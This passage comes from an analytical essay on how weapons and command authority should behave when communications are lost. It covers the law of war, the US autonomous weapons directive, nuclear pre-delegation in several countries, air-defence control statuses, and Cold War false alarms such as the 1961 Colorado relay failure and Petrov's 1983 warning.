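More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including Russia, Ukraine and most members of NATO. The United States signed but never ratified it, and Israel, Iran, India, Pakistan and Turkey are not parties. States outside the protocol are still bound by customary law, the rules that grow out of the general practice of states and apply without a treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross regards the duty to verify as customary, but the presumption in cases of doubt is more contested. Britain, for example, ratified the protocol with a statement that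 the presumption about persons applies only where substantial doubt remains after assessing the available information, and that it does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops.

The United States used to reject the presumption. In early editions of its Law of War Manual, the main legal guide for the US armed forces, the Pentagon said that customary law contained no such presumption. In July 2023 it reversed this position and revised the manual to tell commanders to presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. This brought US guidance much closer to the protocol, but the Pentagon can change the manual again without a treaty or a vote in Congress.

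The content of this guidance matters more now that the Pentagon wants its suppliers to set fewer limits. The Arms Control Association reports that on January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered a policy requiring AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons, and in February and March the Pentagon took coercive action against the company. If a supplier sets no limits, the main remaining limits are the law and the Pentagon's own policy.

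All of these duties still apply after a link is lost, but the loss changes what is feasible. An operator who loses live video can no longer keep checking the target. Commanders who expect jamming know before launch that later checks may be impossible, so they should verify more beforehand or choose a weapon with a shorter flight or a narrower search area. Otherwise, a force could escape the duty to verify by choosing weapons that cannot report back.

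The duty to stop an attack is harder to apply after the link is lost, because the new facts have to become apparent to somebody. Artillery shells are lawful even though nobody can recall them, but they land within a minute or two, so little can change after the crew fires. For a weapon that searches for hours, limits on time and area have to provide much of the protection that a recall order otherwise would.

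The presumption of civilian status also has a gap, because it applies only when somebody has doubts. Early in the war with Iran in 2026, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the school was labeled a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. A confident but outdated label gives a commander no reason to doubt it, but checking its date or asking for a new image might. In such cases the duty to verify protects civilians better than the presumption does, but a broken link makes that duty harder to carry out.

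### Do the directive's definitions still work?

The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and they can do that before launch. Even officials describe the directive in conflicting ways. In June 2026 a defence official told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when forces use autonomous capabilities. Horowitz had already called this a myth, and he is right about the text, which does not contain the phrase "in the loop".

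Human Rights Watch objects that nobody has defined "appropriate". It wants a ban on weapons that select and engage targets without "meaningful human control", and on autonomous weapons that target people. Horowitz explains that the US government rejects the phrase "meaningful human control" because it suggests a degree of supervision that many existing guided weapons do not have.

This disagreement matters in practice when links are lost. If control means being able to intervene until impact, a ban would rule out autonomous weapons wherever jamming works, and many ordinary missiles would fail the same standard. If judgment before launch is always enough, a commander could approve a week of unsupervised attacks in one order. Neither extreme is attractive. Even without a link, an attack keeps most of the benefit of human judgment if the flight is short, the area is small, and someone has recently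 checked the target.

The weakest word in the directive's definitions for a weapon that has lost its link is "selected", whether or not they are extended to cover targeting software, as CSIS wants. The directive does not specify how recent a selection must be. A tank that an operator selected six hours ago is still a selected target, even if everything around it has changed. The commander's time limit may solve this in practice, but it would be safer to state how long a selection stays valid and what the weapon must do when that time runs out.

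The Pentagon has an opportunity to do this because the White House ordered an annual review of the directive as well as the overdue 2026 revision. In a letter to Hegseth, US Senator Gallego (2026) warns that a hurried rewrite could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He adds that an adversary might provoke such an accident to get allies to restrict US access to their bases and airspace. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was less worried because he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons.

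Congress may also act. According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate committee's draft would write the current review process into law, while the House committee's would leave more of the details to the Pentagon.

The next version should restore the 2012 sentence. This would give testers a clear requirement for every armed drone that is not an autonomous weapon: if the link fails, the drone may finish the attack it was given but may not start another. The Pentagon could still approve autonomous weapons, since the sentence never applied to them, and terminal guidance would remain legal because the operator has already chosen the target.

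## Who may use force when headquarters cannot be reached?

A commander who loses contact with headquarters may already have permission to use force. Granting that permission in advance is called pre-delegation. A pre-delegation order must specify who holds the authority, what triggers it, what the holder must check first, what the holder may then do, and when the authority ends. For example, an order might allow a coastal battery's crew to fire on any unidentified ship after an hour without contact from headquarters. That order specifies the holder, the trigger and the permitted action, but it includes no required check and no end to the authority.

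Nuclear weapons provide the best-documented case. Feaver and Geers explain in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* that political leaders want these weapons always to be available, even after a surprise attack, and never to go off by accident or be used without authority. Leaders also want tighter civilian control over them than over other weapons. Pre-delegation, which authorizes commanders in advance to act without asking the president, makes the weapons more available but also makes it possible for a commander to use them against the president's wishes.

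### Eisenhower's instructions

In the mid-1950s the United States had almost no early warning and no efficient way to send a nuclear order to its forces, according to Knight-Boyle's *All the King's Weapons*. In April 1956 President Eisenhower allowed air defence forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the country. A year later, Smith and Bowie's *Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1957) advised the secretary of state to accept a broader plan. It would let the Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers, use nuclear weapons if an attack cut its contact with the president. Eisenhower signed a wider authorization on May 22, 1957, but it could not take effect until officials wrote detailed instructions. He first approved these in January 1959 and kept revising them until May 1960, according to Burr's *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* (2020).

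The 1957 authorization could extend down to the commanders of numbered armies, fleets and air forces, but no lower, according to *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*, a 1958 analysis by the executive secretary of the National Security Council. Eisenhower wanted fewer commanders to hold this authority. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified records, reports that in December 1958 he did not want it to pass to the head of the Seventh Army in Europe, for example, without his specific approval. Feaver and Geers write that up to seven senior commanders held it.

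Some officers much lower in the chain of command may also have thought they had the authority to use nuclear weapons. The newspaper report *Minor officers ’had N-attack authority’* covers a 1977 news conference by Daniel Ellsberg, who had studied nuclear command for the Pentagon. He recalled a major in South Korea in 1960 who had 12 aircraft, each with a 1.1-megaton bomb, and felt he could send them to targets in Russia and China. The claim rests on Ellsberg's account, and no released document gives a major such authority. But if the major had lost communications, nobody could have corrected him.

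Commanders could act on their own only in an emergency, when the "urgency of time and circumstances" clearly ruled out a decision by the president or a successor. This covered both a dead link and a working one that left too little time for an answer, and the commander had to judge how much time there was. The emergency also had to involve an attack, defined as a major assault that posed a vital and immediate threat to the country or to major US forces. Lay doubted parts of this definition, which counted a single submarine trying to enter a major port underwater as an attack. The draft also let commanders assume that an unidentified attacker belonged to the Soviet bloc, and Lay asked whether the attacker might instead come from a Middle Eastern country.

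Most of the surviving text on checks comes from instructions to individual commanders, probably drafted in late 1959. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* explains that the president was granting the authority to retaliate because an attack might disrupt communications. The head of the Strategic Air Command (SAC) had to ensure that nobody assumed this authority "through accident or misinformation". He could retaliate only if he was unable to reach the Joint Chiefs and approved procedures had confirmed that a nuclear attack on the United States had occurred.

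The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* contains a looser rule. The Atlantic commander had to identify every possible communications channel in advance and use all available means to find out whether an attack had occurred. Once he had established that communications were impossible, he could "assume that an attack has occurred on the United States". Treating lost communications as evidence of an attack fits badly with Eisenhower's demand, quoted in the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998), that a commander must know "in fact" that a nuclear attack had happened. A thorough search for a working channel would reduce the risk of a mistake, but censors removed most of the procedure, so outsiders cannot judge how thorough the required search was.

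Commanders could use nuclear weapons only in "circumstances of grave necessity", a phrase that also appears in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Europe*. The released text does not define it. Commanders could retaliate for an attack on the United States only against the enemy identified as responsible, and strikes from an ally's territory had to respect any agreement with that ally. The looser rules for defending US forces allowed nuclear strikes on all parts of the attacking force, including those inside the Soviet bloc. Lay warned that with long-range weapons such a defence might amount to retaliation.

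Eisenhower's instructions to commanders made no general distinction between nuclear and conventional attacks on US forces overseas, as Burr (2001) points out in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*. If Soviet-led armies had overrun US troops in West Germany with tanks and artillery, the American commander in Europe could have been the first to use nuclear weapons.

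The authority ended as soon as the commander could communicate with the president or a successor. The Atlantic commander therefore had to warn his bomber crews that he might recall them before they reached their targets. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile, so ending the authority could not stop missiles already launched. Feaver and Geers add that handing control back would have been difficult in any fast-moving crisis.

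### What later presidents changed

Eisenhower and an aide explained the arrangement to John F. Kennedy on January 19, 1961, the day before he took office. On January 30 Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, warned him in writing that a subordinate who faced a substantial Russian military action and could not reach the president might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Kennedy kept the instructions anyway. According to Burr, he did not want to overturn a major military decision by Eisenhower, who had commanded the D-Day landings.

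Robert McNamara, his defence secretary, also had doubts. In January 1963 he told other officials that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack, and he concluded that only the president should decide how to respond. Yet in March 1964 he recommended that President Johnson approve an updated version. Johnson did so on March 26, describing it as "basically the same" as Eisenhower's.

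Bundy set out that version during the election campaign that autumn in a single page, *Summary of the existing plans for emergency use of nuclear weapons* (Bundy, 1964), which lists four emergencies. Commanders could use nuclear weapons against military targets in the air or at sea if nuclear weapons were coming by air or through space, or if an enemy was about to fire missiles from the sea. They could do so without contacting the president if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack. After a nuclear attack on the United States, they had to make every effort to reach the president before striking the Soviet Union. After a major assault on US forces abroad or at sea, they had to make every effort to reach him consistent with preserving their command, and could then strike the hostile forces but not the Soviet Union.

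This design is better than a single rule for every emergency because it gave commanders the most freedom where they could do the least damage to civilians. Bundy traced the design to Eisenhower's belief that hitting only military forces was far less serious. That belief holds up reasonably well for a small warhead exploding high above Canada, but less well for a nuclear strike on a submarine that turns out not to have been attacking.

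Four years later, Johnson's advisers told him that the instructions, code-named Furtherance, were dangerous. According to *Notes of the Meeting* (1968), if an attack killed the president or he could not be found, the orders called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China. The advisers recommended a response against one country or the other, a limited option in case the attack was small or accidental, and a conventional response to a conventional attack. Johnson approved the changes the next day.

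China's earlier inclusion on the list is odd, because Eisenhower's drafts limited retaliation to the enemy responsible and Bundy's summary named only the Soviet Union. Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, notes that the first joint US war plan treated all the communist countries as one target set, and that the 1964 instructions apparently lacked an explicit order to spare China. If that is right, what the instructions permitted depended on the war plan, a separate document, and a president could approve the instructions without seeing what they would set off.

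Knight-Boyle concludes that the United States eventually abolished nuclear pre-delegation. The last formal authority seems to have belonged to the commander of North American air defence, who kept it until 1992. Missile submarine crews could still technically launch without outside contact until 1997, when the Pentagon finished fitting coded locks. Better warning and communications had made pre-delegation less necessary. Feaver and Geers were more cautious in 2017, writing that the public does not know whether any such authority survives. The Pentagon's 2024 nuclear guidance calls the president the sole authority, but that alone does not rule out delegation, since US policy already reserved the decision to the president when Eisenhower delegated it.

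### A deterrent that nobody could mention

Pre-delegation can discourage an enemy from trying to win a nuclear war by killing the president, but only if the enemy knows about it. Eisenhower wanted only six or seven commanders to read the pre-delegation instructions, and each had to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. His secretary of state feared that allies would learn of them and try to restrict US nuclear weapons or expel US forces.

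Part of the secret came out in 1957, when the general in charge of continental air defence told a magazine that he could fire nuclear rockets at hostile aircraft without asking Washington. After the New York Times reported this a year later, the Pentagon tightened its ban on public comment, according to the National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010). A head of the Strategic Air Command also told Congress that he had "conditional authority". But when Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate, raised the subject during the 1964 campaign, Johnson denied that any such authority existed. Bundy advised him to make a statement, and Johnson never corrected the record.

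If Soviet planners believed Johnson rather than the generals, they would have concluded that a strike on Washington might paralyse the American response. The United States therefore ran the full risk of a mistaken launch, while any deterrent benefit depended on leaks and guesswork. Secrecy also shielded the arrangement from proper criticism. Even experts writing top-secret studies of weak communications could not discuss it freely, and *Authority to order the use of nuclear weapons*, a study prepared for Congress in the 1970s, could not establish whether any president had delegated his power.

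Some secrecy is necessary because an enemy who knows the exact trigger and checks may find a way around them. A government can avoid much of this risk by announcing that the authority exists but keeping the details secret.

### Britain, the Soviet Union and North Korea

Each new British prime minister writes identical letters to the captains of the country's four missile submarines, to be read only if a nuclear attack has destroyed the government. The government acknowledges these "letters of last resort" but has never released one, and officials destroy them unopened when a prime minister leaves office. Most of what is known about their content comes from former officials and the historian Peter Hennessy. According to these accounts, a letter may tell the captain to retaliate, hold fire, use his own judgment or place the submarine under an ally's command. Before opening the letter, the captain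 reportedly checks, among other things, whether BBC Radio 4 is still on the air. An enemy knows that destroying London would not disable the submarines but cannot predict what their captains would do.

The Soviet Union built a more mechanical system, Perimeter, which entered service in the mid-1980s. Almost everything outsiders know about it comes from testimony, mainly from Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked on Soviet nuclear communications. In his account, leaders would switch the system on in a crisis. Sensors would then monitor for light, radiation and ground shocks that might come from nuclear explosions, while other equipment tested the links to the General Staff. If there were explosions and the links were dead, authority would pass to a small crew in a deep bunker. The crew could launch rockets that would fly across the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving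 missiles.

Feaver and Geers cite Perimeter, under its Western nickname "Dead Hand", as an example of near-automatic retaliation. If Yarynich was right, that is partly misleading, because the bunker crew still had to act, though it is unclear how freely they could have refused. Yarynich also thought the design was meant to encourage restraint, because leaders who trusted it could wait for proof of an attack instead of launching on a warning that might be false. But Moscow kept Perimeter secret during the Cold War, so it had the same weakness as a deterrent as Eisenhower's instructions. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said publicly that the system was still in service.

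North Korea made its policy public in a law of September 8, 2022, which gives Kim Jong Un sole command of the country's nuclear forces. If a hostile attack endangers the command system, the law orders a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" under a plan decided in advance. This trigger is loose, because the command system can be in danger while Kim is still alive and reachable. The law is better evidence of what North Korea wants its enemies to believe than of what its forces can do.

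| Part | United States, 1959 | Britain | Soviet Perimeter | North Korea, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holder | A few senior commanders | The submarine's captain | A crew in a bunker | Not stated |
| Trigger | A major attack, with no link to the president or no time | An attack has destroyed the government | Signs of nuclear explosions and dead links, after leaders switch the system on | An attack endangers the command system |
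| Check | Confirm the attack, or try every channel | Several tests, which reportedly include BBC radio | Sensor readings and tests of the links | Not stated |
| Permitted action | Defence, or retaliation against the enemy responsible | Whatever the letter orders | Send launch orders to surviving missiles | A strike under a plan decided in advance |
| End | Contact with the president returns | Not public | Unclear | Not stated |
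| Main evidence | Censored documents | Official acknowledgement and testimony | Testimony | Published law |

### Conventional forces

Militaries have always had to give some authority in advance, and Feaver and Geers note that naval captains sailed for centuries with orders for when they would be out of reach. In the modern version, called mission command, the commander tells subordinates what the operation must achieve and why, and lets them decide how. For example, a company may have orders to seize a bridge so that a brigade can cross a river. If the company loses its radio and finds the bridge destroyed, its captain may secure a nearby ford without waiting for a new order, because the captain knows that the brigade needs to cross.

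Mission command lets subordinates choose their methods, but the rules of engagement still apply. If those rules prohibit artillery fire on a village, that prohibition remains in force when the radio fails.

Under the US standing rules of engagement, whose 2005 edition is partly public, a unit commander has the right and duty to defend the unit against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent, whether or not headquarters can be reached. Hostile intent includes the threat of imminent force. A ship that has lost contact may therefore shoot at an aircraft that is attacking it. Self-defence would not normally allow the captain to bomb the aircraft's home airfield the next day, because the ship would no longer be under attack.

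Air defence has the most precise rules, because batteries share the sky with friendly aircraft and often have only seconds to decide. Headquarters gives each battery one of three weapons control statuses. Under "weapons hold", the crew may fire only in self-defence or on a formal order. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at aircraft they have positively identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", they may fire at anything they have not positively identified as friendly. If an aircraft does not answer an IFF query, a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft are equipped to answer, the crew may therefore fire at it under "weapons free", but under "weapons tight" they need more evidence that it is hostile.

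In US doctrine, a battery that loses all communication with higher headquarters is in autonomous operation. The term refers to the crew and does not mean that the weapon selects its own targets. The battery commander takes full responsibility for deciding which hostile targets to engage under the existing rules of engagement. Losing the link does not by itself loosen the weapons control status, so a battery under "tight" when its radio failed should stay under "tight" unless its orders name another status for that case.

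Measured against the five parts, this grant is far more complete than North Korea's law. The battery commander holds the authority, the loss of all communications triggers it, identification is the check, the rules of engagement limit the action, and restored contact ends it. The grant's weakness is that the information behind the weapons status goes out of date. Headquarters may have declared "weapons free" because no friendly aircraft were due for an hour. If the link fails and a damaged friendly bomber returns early with a broken transponder, the crew could fire at it without breaking any rule. Cut-off batteries have shot down friendly aircraft. A safer order would state when "weapons free" expires and have the battery revert to "weapons tight" at that time if it has heard nothing.

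### The comparison with cyber operations

Feaver and Geers compare cyber operations with the nuclear experience, since cyber defenders may also have no time to ask for authorization. Both kinds of attack can be fast and surprising, and both require specialists whom political leaders may not fully understand. In a network, even specialists may be too slow, so software may need the authority to act.

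A victim often cannot tell who is behind a cyberattack, whereas a ballistic missile's path shows where it came from. The likely damage is also much smaller than in a nuclear war, so the risks of pre-delegation are harder to justify. Feaver and Geers conclude that if cyber commanders receive advance authority, it will probably be for defence, and that they may need less of it than they expect. In 2008, for example, malicious code reached US military networks on a flash drive plugged into a laptop in the Middle East. The Pentagon could ban flash drives without knowing for certain who had sent the code.

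The comparison is useful for military decision aids, but "defensive" is too broad a category to carry over, because it covers both blocking suspicious traffic on one's own network and firing a missile at an aircraft approaching one's own base. An administrator who blocks the wrong traffic can restore it within minutes, but a crew cannot undo shooting down the wrong aircraft. Advance authority is safe in the flash-drive case because the action was reversible and did not require knowing who the attacker was. Few uses of a weapon meet either condition, though jamming a drone that may be hostile comes closer than shooting it down.

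### Which parts can software hold?

Software can enforce some portion of each part, but some portion always depends on judgment:

| Part | What software can enforce | What a person must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | Only someone with valid credentials can act | Who has lawfully replaced a dead or missing superior |
| Trigger | No authenticated message has arrived for a set time | Whether waiting would make the attack impossible to stop |
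| Check | The crew has tried every listed channel | Whether silence and fragments amount to an attack |
| Permitted action | Types of target, area and number of shots | Whether the need is grave enough |
| End | The authority lapses at a set time or on an authenticated recall | How long the original reasons will stay valid |

Even the list of people who hold this authority can be wrong. When the Joint Chiefs briefed Johnson in March 1964, an aide noted that if neither the president nor a vice president was available, power would pass to McNamara. There was no vice president at the time, and by law the Speaker of the House came next. Software would have enforced whichever list somebody had loaded. Target plans can be wrong too, as the inclusion of China showed. A program can keep a strike within its approved plan, but it cannot detect that the plan covers a country that did nothing.

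The trigger that gives a commander authority to use force needs the most care, because an enemy can cause it. An hour of silence can come from a jammer or a broken antenna, so a timer alone should never be enough to release a weapon. A timer can keep a commander from claiming the authority too early, but a person should still have to determine that an attack is under way and that waiting would be worse than acting.

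Many US nuclear weapons have a lock that prevents their use until someone enters a code. If the code has to come from headquarters, pre-delegation cannot work when communications are lost, so the commander must already hold everything needed to give a valid order. Feaver and Geers point out that such a commander could also make an unauthorised order look genuine to subordinates. Software at the battery or on the submarine has the same problem when it cannot contact anyone outside. It can record what the commander did and refuse a target outside the permitted area, but it cannot check the commander's claim that the need is grave.

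Software could improve on Eisenhower's instructions most by changing how the authority ends. His commanders kept it until contact returned, so a commander who never regained contact would have kept it indefinitely. Software could instead apply a time limit, which works without contact. If a coastal battery's authority to fire on unidentified ships lapsed after six hours, the crew could then fire only in self-defence, even if headquarters was still silent. An enemy who knew about the limit could jam communications for seven hours and then move. This is a serious objection for a nuclear deterrent, but it matters less for the battery, whose crew could still shoot at any ship that attacked them.

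## Why did warning systems report attacks that were not happening?

A commander who cannot reach headquarters has to judge whether an attack is under way, and warning computers have sometimes been wrong about this. These early decision aids turned radar and satellite data into a count of incoming missiles, and officers decided how to respond. Six false alarms between 1960 and 1995 are well known. Sensors misread something harmless in 1960 and 1983, and computers passed on false data in 1979 and 1980. In 1961 the only sign of an attack was that the communication lines had gone dead. In 1995 a real rocket set off the alarm, but it was carrying scientific instruments.

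| Case | Fault | What operators saw | Time available | Check that settled it | Steps already taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thule, October 5, 1960 | Radar echoes from the rising Moon | The highest alarm level | About 15 minutes | The computer predicted no impact points | None in the official histories |
| Lost contact, November 24, 1961 | Backup lines shared one point in Colorado | A fault signal from the radars, then dead lines | 15 minutes or less | The lines came back after about four minutes | Armed bombers taxied to their runways |
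| Exercise data, November 9, 1979 | Simulated attack data on live screens | A mass missile attack | Up to 30 minutes, less for missiles from submarines | Satellites and radars showed nothing | Fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off |
| Chip failure, June 3, 1980 | A chip put 2s in place of zeros | Two missiles, then 200, then other numbers | Up to 30 minutes, less for missiles from submarines | Satellites and radars showed nothing | Bomber crews started engines, and a command aircraft took off |
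| Soviet satellite, September 26, 1983 | Sunlight reflected off high clouds | One launch, then four more | Up to 30 minutes | Ground radars later saw nothing | None known |
| Norwegian rocket, January 25, 1995 | Notice of the launch never reached the radar crews | A rocket resembling a submarine's missile | Perhaps 10 minutes | Radar showed it flying away from Russia | Aides activated President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase |

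### An echo from the Moon

The first US radar station built to detect long-range missiles opened at Thule, Greenland, at the start of October 1960. It reported to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command in Colorado Springs. According to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official Air Force study, the new network was supposed to give at least 15 minutes' warning.

On October 5 the Moon rose in front of the radar at Thule and set off the highest alarm level. A radar measures distance by how long an echo takes to return. An echo from the Moon takes about two and a half seconds, and by then the radar has sent out more pulses. A computer that matches the echo to one of these later pulses will place the Moon far too close. Thule's tracking radar, which was meant to reduce false alarms, was not finished until the following July.

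NORAD's officers treated the alarm as false because no impact predictions followed. The computer should have been able to estimate where a real missile would land. The Moon also took 20 minutes to climb from the lower of the radar's two beams to the upper one, which is very slow for a missile with a total flight time of 33 to 46 minutes. Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues also report in *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972* that both NORAD and the Strategic Air Command (SAC) judged the alarm false.

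*The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) gives a more dramatic, popular version, in which the signals indicated a massive attack with 99.9 percent certainty. Neither official history gives that figure in its account of the alarm. The figure may reflect what the alarm level was supposed to mean, but it does not describe what the officers believed.

### The lines that went dead

The alarm of November 1961 is the most relevant to lost communications. *4-Minute Nightmare* (Fryklund, 1962), a newspaper report from the following spring, gives the fullest early account. At 5 a.m., lights on a signal board at SAC headquarters in Omaha, Nebraska, showed that something had gone wrong with the missile-warning radars. The officers tried to check with Colorado Springs, but the lines there were dead too.

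SAC officers knew that an enemy might well start a war by destroying the radars. A working radar that detects nothing is evidence against an attack, but a radar that has stopped reporting could be broken, cut off or destroyed. The only explanation besides an attack was an equipment fault, which seemed unlikely because SAC had several backup circuits and, in theory, could not lose contact with the radars and Colorado Springs at the same moment.

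The theory was wrong. The backup lines all ran together at one point, and the trouble occurred there.

Ray's account of the network shows why the officers could have believed in the backups. Thule had two routes to Colorado Springs. One used an undersea cable to Newfoundland, then relay stations through New York, Georgia and Texas. The other, fully operational for only ten weeks, bounced radio signals off the lower atmosphere to Baffin Island and continued through Labrador. The second radar station, at Clear in Alaska, also had two routes, one roughly along the Alaska Highway and the other partly by undersea cable to Washington state. The four routes were far apart for much of their length, but they all ended at Colorado Springs.

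SAC also depended on NORAD for the radar data. In 1960, according to Wainstein and colleagues, Air Force headquarters had rejected a plan to send missile-raid information directly from the radars to SAC. A single break could therefore cause both the fault signal from the radars and the dead telephone lines, which looked like two separate pieces of evidence.

Suppose each of four lines is out of order 1 percent of the time. If they fail independently, all four will be down together about one hundred-millionth of the time, and an officer who loses them all has good reason to suspect an enemy. If they share a relay that is down a tenth of one percent of the time, an accidental blackout of all four is about 100,000 times more likely. The officers reasoned soundly from a mistaken belief about how the lines were connected.

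Without waiting for an explanation, General Thomas Power, SAC's commander, ordered all the bombers on alert to taxi to their runways and be ready to take off. They already carried hydrogen bombs. Strategic Air Command (1991), an official history, records that half of SAC's bombers and tankers had been on ground alert since July, after President Kennedy raised the target from one-third. SAC let the aircraft keep moving after the lines came back, and the whole alert force was ready twelve and a half minutes after Power's order.

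Power could have ordered the bombers into the air, but he chose a step he could easily reverse. Goldstein and Miller's *Accidental War* cites a New York Times report that he did not alert the president because he suspected a signal failure. Even if the bombers had taken off, they would have turned back unless they received a further order. Fryklund reports that commanders would have had at least two hours to investigate before sending that order.

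Sources disagree about how SAC learned that there was no attack. In Fryklund's account, the lines came back after slightly more than four minutes. The Canadian Pugwash Group's *20 mishaps that might have started a nuclear war* adds that a B-52 bomber flying near Thule contacted the radar station by radio. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Threatening Coincidence* claims that only this contact averted a response. The radio call is plausible, since SAC had begun to keep a bomber near Thule that year for this purpose. But the claim that it alone prevented a response is weak, because the lines came back within minutes and Power had not ordered an attack. The Pugwash version also says SAC lost contact with a third radar station, in England, but that station did not start operating until 1963.

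The exact fault is uncertain. Disaster-Wise (2014), a blog, blames a telephone technician's error at a microwave relay on Black Forest Road, near Colorado Springs. The German foundation blames an AT&T switch in Colorado, and in a widely repeated version, a motor overheated at a relay station. The Pentagon refused to publish the cause in 1962, so these accounts are hard to check, but they agree that one failure in Colorado cut every route.

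Treating silence as a possible attack is reasonable. Wainstein and colleagues point out that an enemy could black out the radars, but that doing so might itself give away the attack. If SAC had ignored such silences, an enemy could have blinded it without raising an alarm. The drawback of the policy is that every broken relay may look like the start of a war. Eisenhower's instructions to the Atlantic commander, which treated lost communications as a sign of attack, carried the same risk with far more serious consequences.

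SAC could reduce this risk by separating the lines, which it had done by April 1962, and by checking on the radars without using those lines, as the bomber near Thule did. The Air Force also planned a Bomb Alarm System to detect and locate nuclear explosions. This system could help distinguish a destroyed station from a disconnected one, as long as its own lines did not pass through the same relay.

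### False data on live screens

On November 9, 1979, a simulated Soviet attack appeared on NORAD's live screens, and the system automatically sent the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the incident in a memo to President Carter, attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed inconsistencies within a minute because they also received some data directly from the sensors. NORAD's screen showed more than 200 missiles on their way from submarines, but the radars were working normally and detected none, and satellites detected no launches. Brown wrote that officials took less than six minutes to establish that the warning was false.

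The National Security Archive gives a less reassuring account than Brown's, in which NORAD concluded eight minutes after the warning that an "attack was underway". Brown had a reason to present the system favourably, since the alarm had already reached the newspapers. The two accounts may also describe different offices. The six-minute figure is therefore not an established fact.

The cause is also less clear than most retellings suggest. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* blames a technician who inserted a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls the wrong-tape story a distortion. It reports that test software somehow reached the regular display, and that NORAD's commander later admitted nobody could reproduce the failure. An unexplained transfer is more worrying than an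 ordinary human mistake like inserting the wrong tape, because it means the staff did not understand how test data could reach the live system.

Brown told Carter that the Pentagon had eliminated the risk of a repeat by forbidding anyone to connect the test computer without advance warning. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *False Events* (1980) describes radar tests four months later in which a simulated target was again mistaken for a real one. The consequences were smaller because that radar was not yet in service.

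The best-known story about the 1979 false alarm may describe one in June 1980. Robert Gates, a former White House aide, wrote that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, got a call at 3 a.m. about 250 incoming missiles and then another about 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed nothing. Other accounts put the 1979 alarm in mid-morning, Washington time. The story better fits the night of June 3, 1980, when the screens showed 200 missiles and later 2,020.

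That alarm started with a message that NORAD constantly sent to the other command posts to reveal dead lines. According to Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, the message had the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles, and a faulty chip randomly changed some of the zeros to 2s. NORAD's staff could not see what their equipment was sending, so when SAC telephoned to ask about the missiles on its screen, they replied that they had no sign of any.

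Within minutes, all the command posts had concluded that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and the command posts were seeing different things. Yet SAC's duty controller had already sent crews to their bombers to start the engines, because he was instructed to do so at any indication of an attack.

The alarm lasted about half an hour. The Pentagon's duty officer then called a threat assessment conference, which brings in more senior officials, to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no danger. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off under the conference's procedures, even though NORAD had already confirmed that there was no threat.

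Three days later NORAD ran the computers in the same configuration to find the fault. The false missiles reappeared, and SAC sent its crews to the bombers again. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) notes that this time the president's emergency command aircraft did not move. NORAD then changed the format of the test message and added a display showing what it was sending. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warnings with data directly from the sensors before alerting the bombers.

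### The Soviet and Russian alarms

The evidence for September 1983 is much thinner. Most of it comes from Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a Soviet satellite control centre near Moscow, and from a retired general, Yury Votintsev. Both spoke publicly only in the 1990s. No Soviet log of the night is public, so outsiders cannot check their memories against one.

In Petrov's account, a new warning satellite reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more. He told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later explained that five missiles were too few for a first strike, that he did not fully trust the new system, and that ground radars had not confirmed the launches. But missiles that had just taken off would still have been below the radars' horizon, so the radars could not yet have confirmed or ruled out an attack. They detected nothing later either. Investigators reportedly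 concluded that sunlight reflected off high clouds had reached the satellite's sensors at an unlucky angle.

Petrov admitted that he was not certain. He deserves credit for reporting his doubts, but he could not launch missiles himself, and his superiors might have waited for the radars whatever he said. The evidence therefore does not show that he alone prevented a nuclear war, as is often claimed.

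In January 1995, scientists launched a large research rocket from Andøya, in northern Norway, to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but the notice did not reach the radar crews. To them, the rocket looked like a missile launched from a submarine, perhaps one meant to blind Russia's radars before a larger attack. Within minutes, tracking showed that it was heading away from Russia. President Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Some specialists doubt that Russia came close to launching anything, and Yeltsin may have had political reasons to publicize the episode.

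### Two ways of seeing a missile

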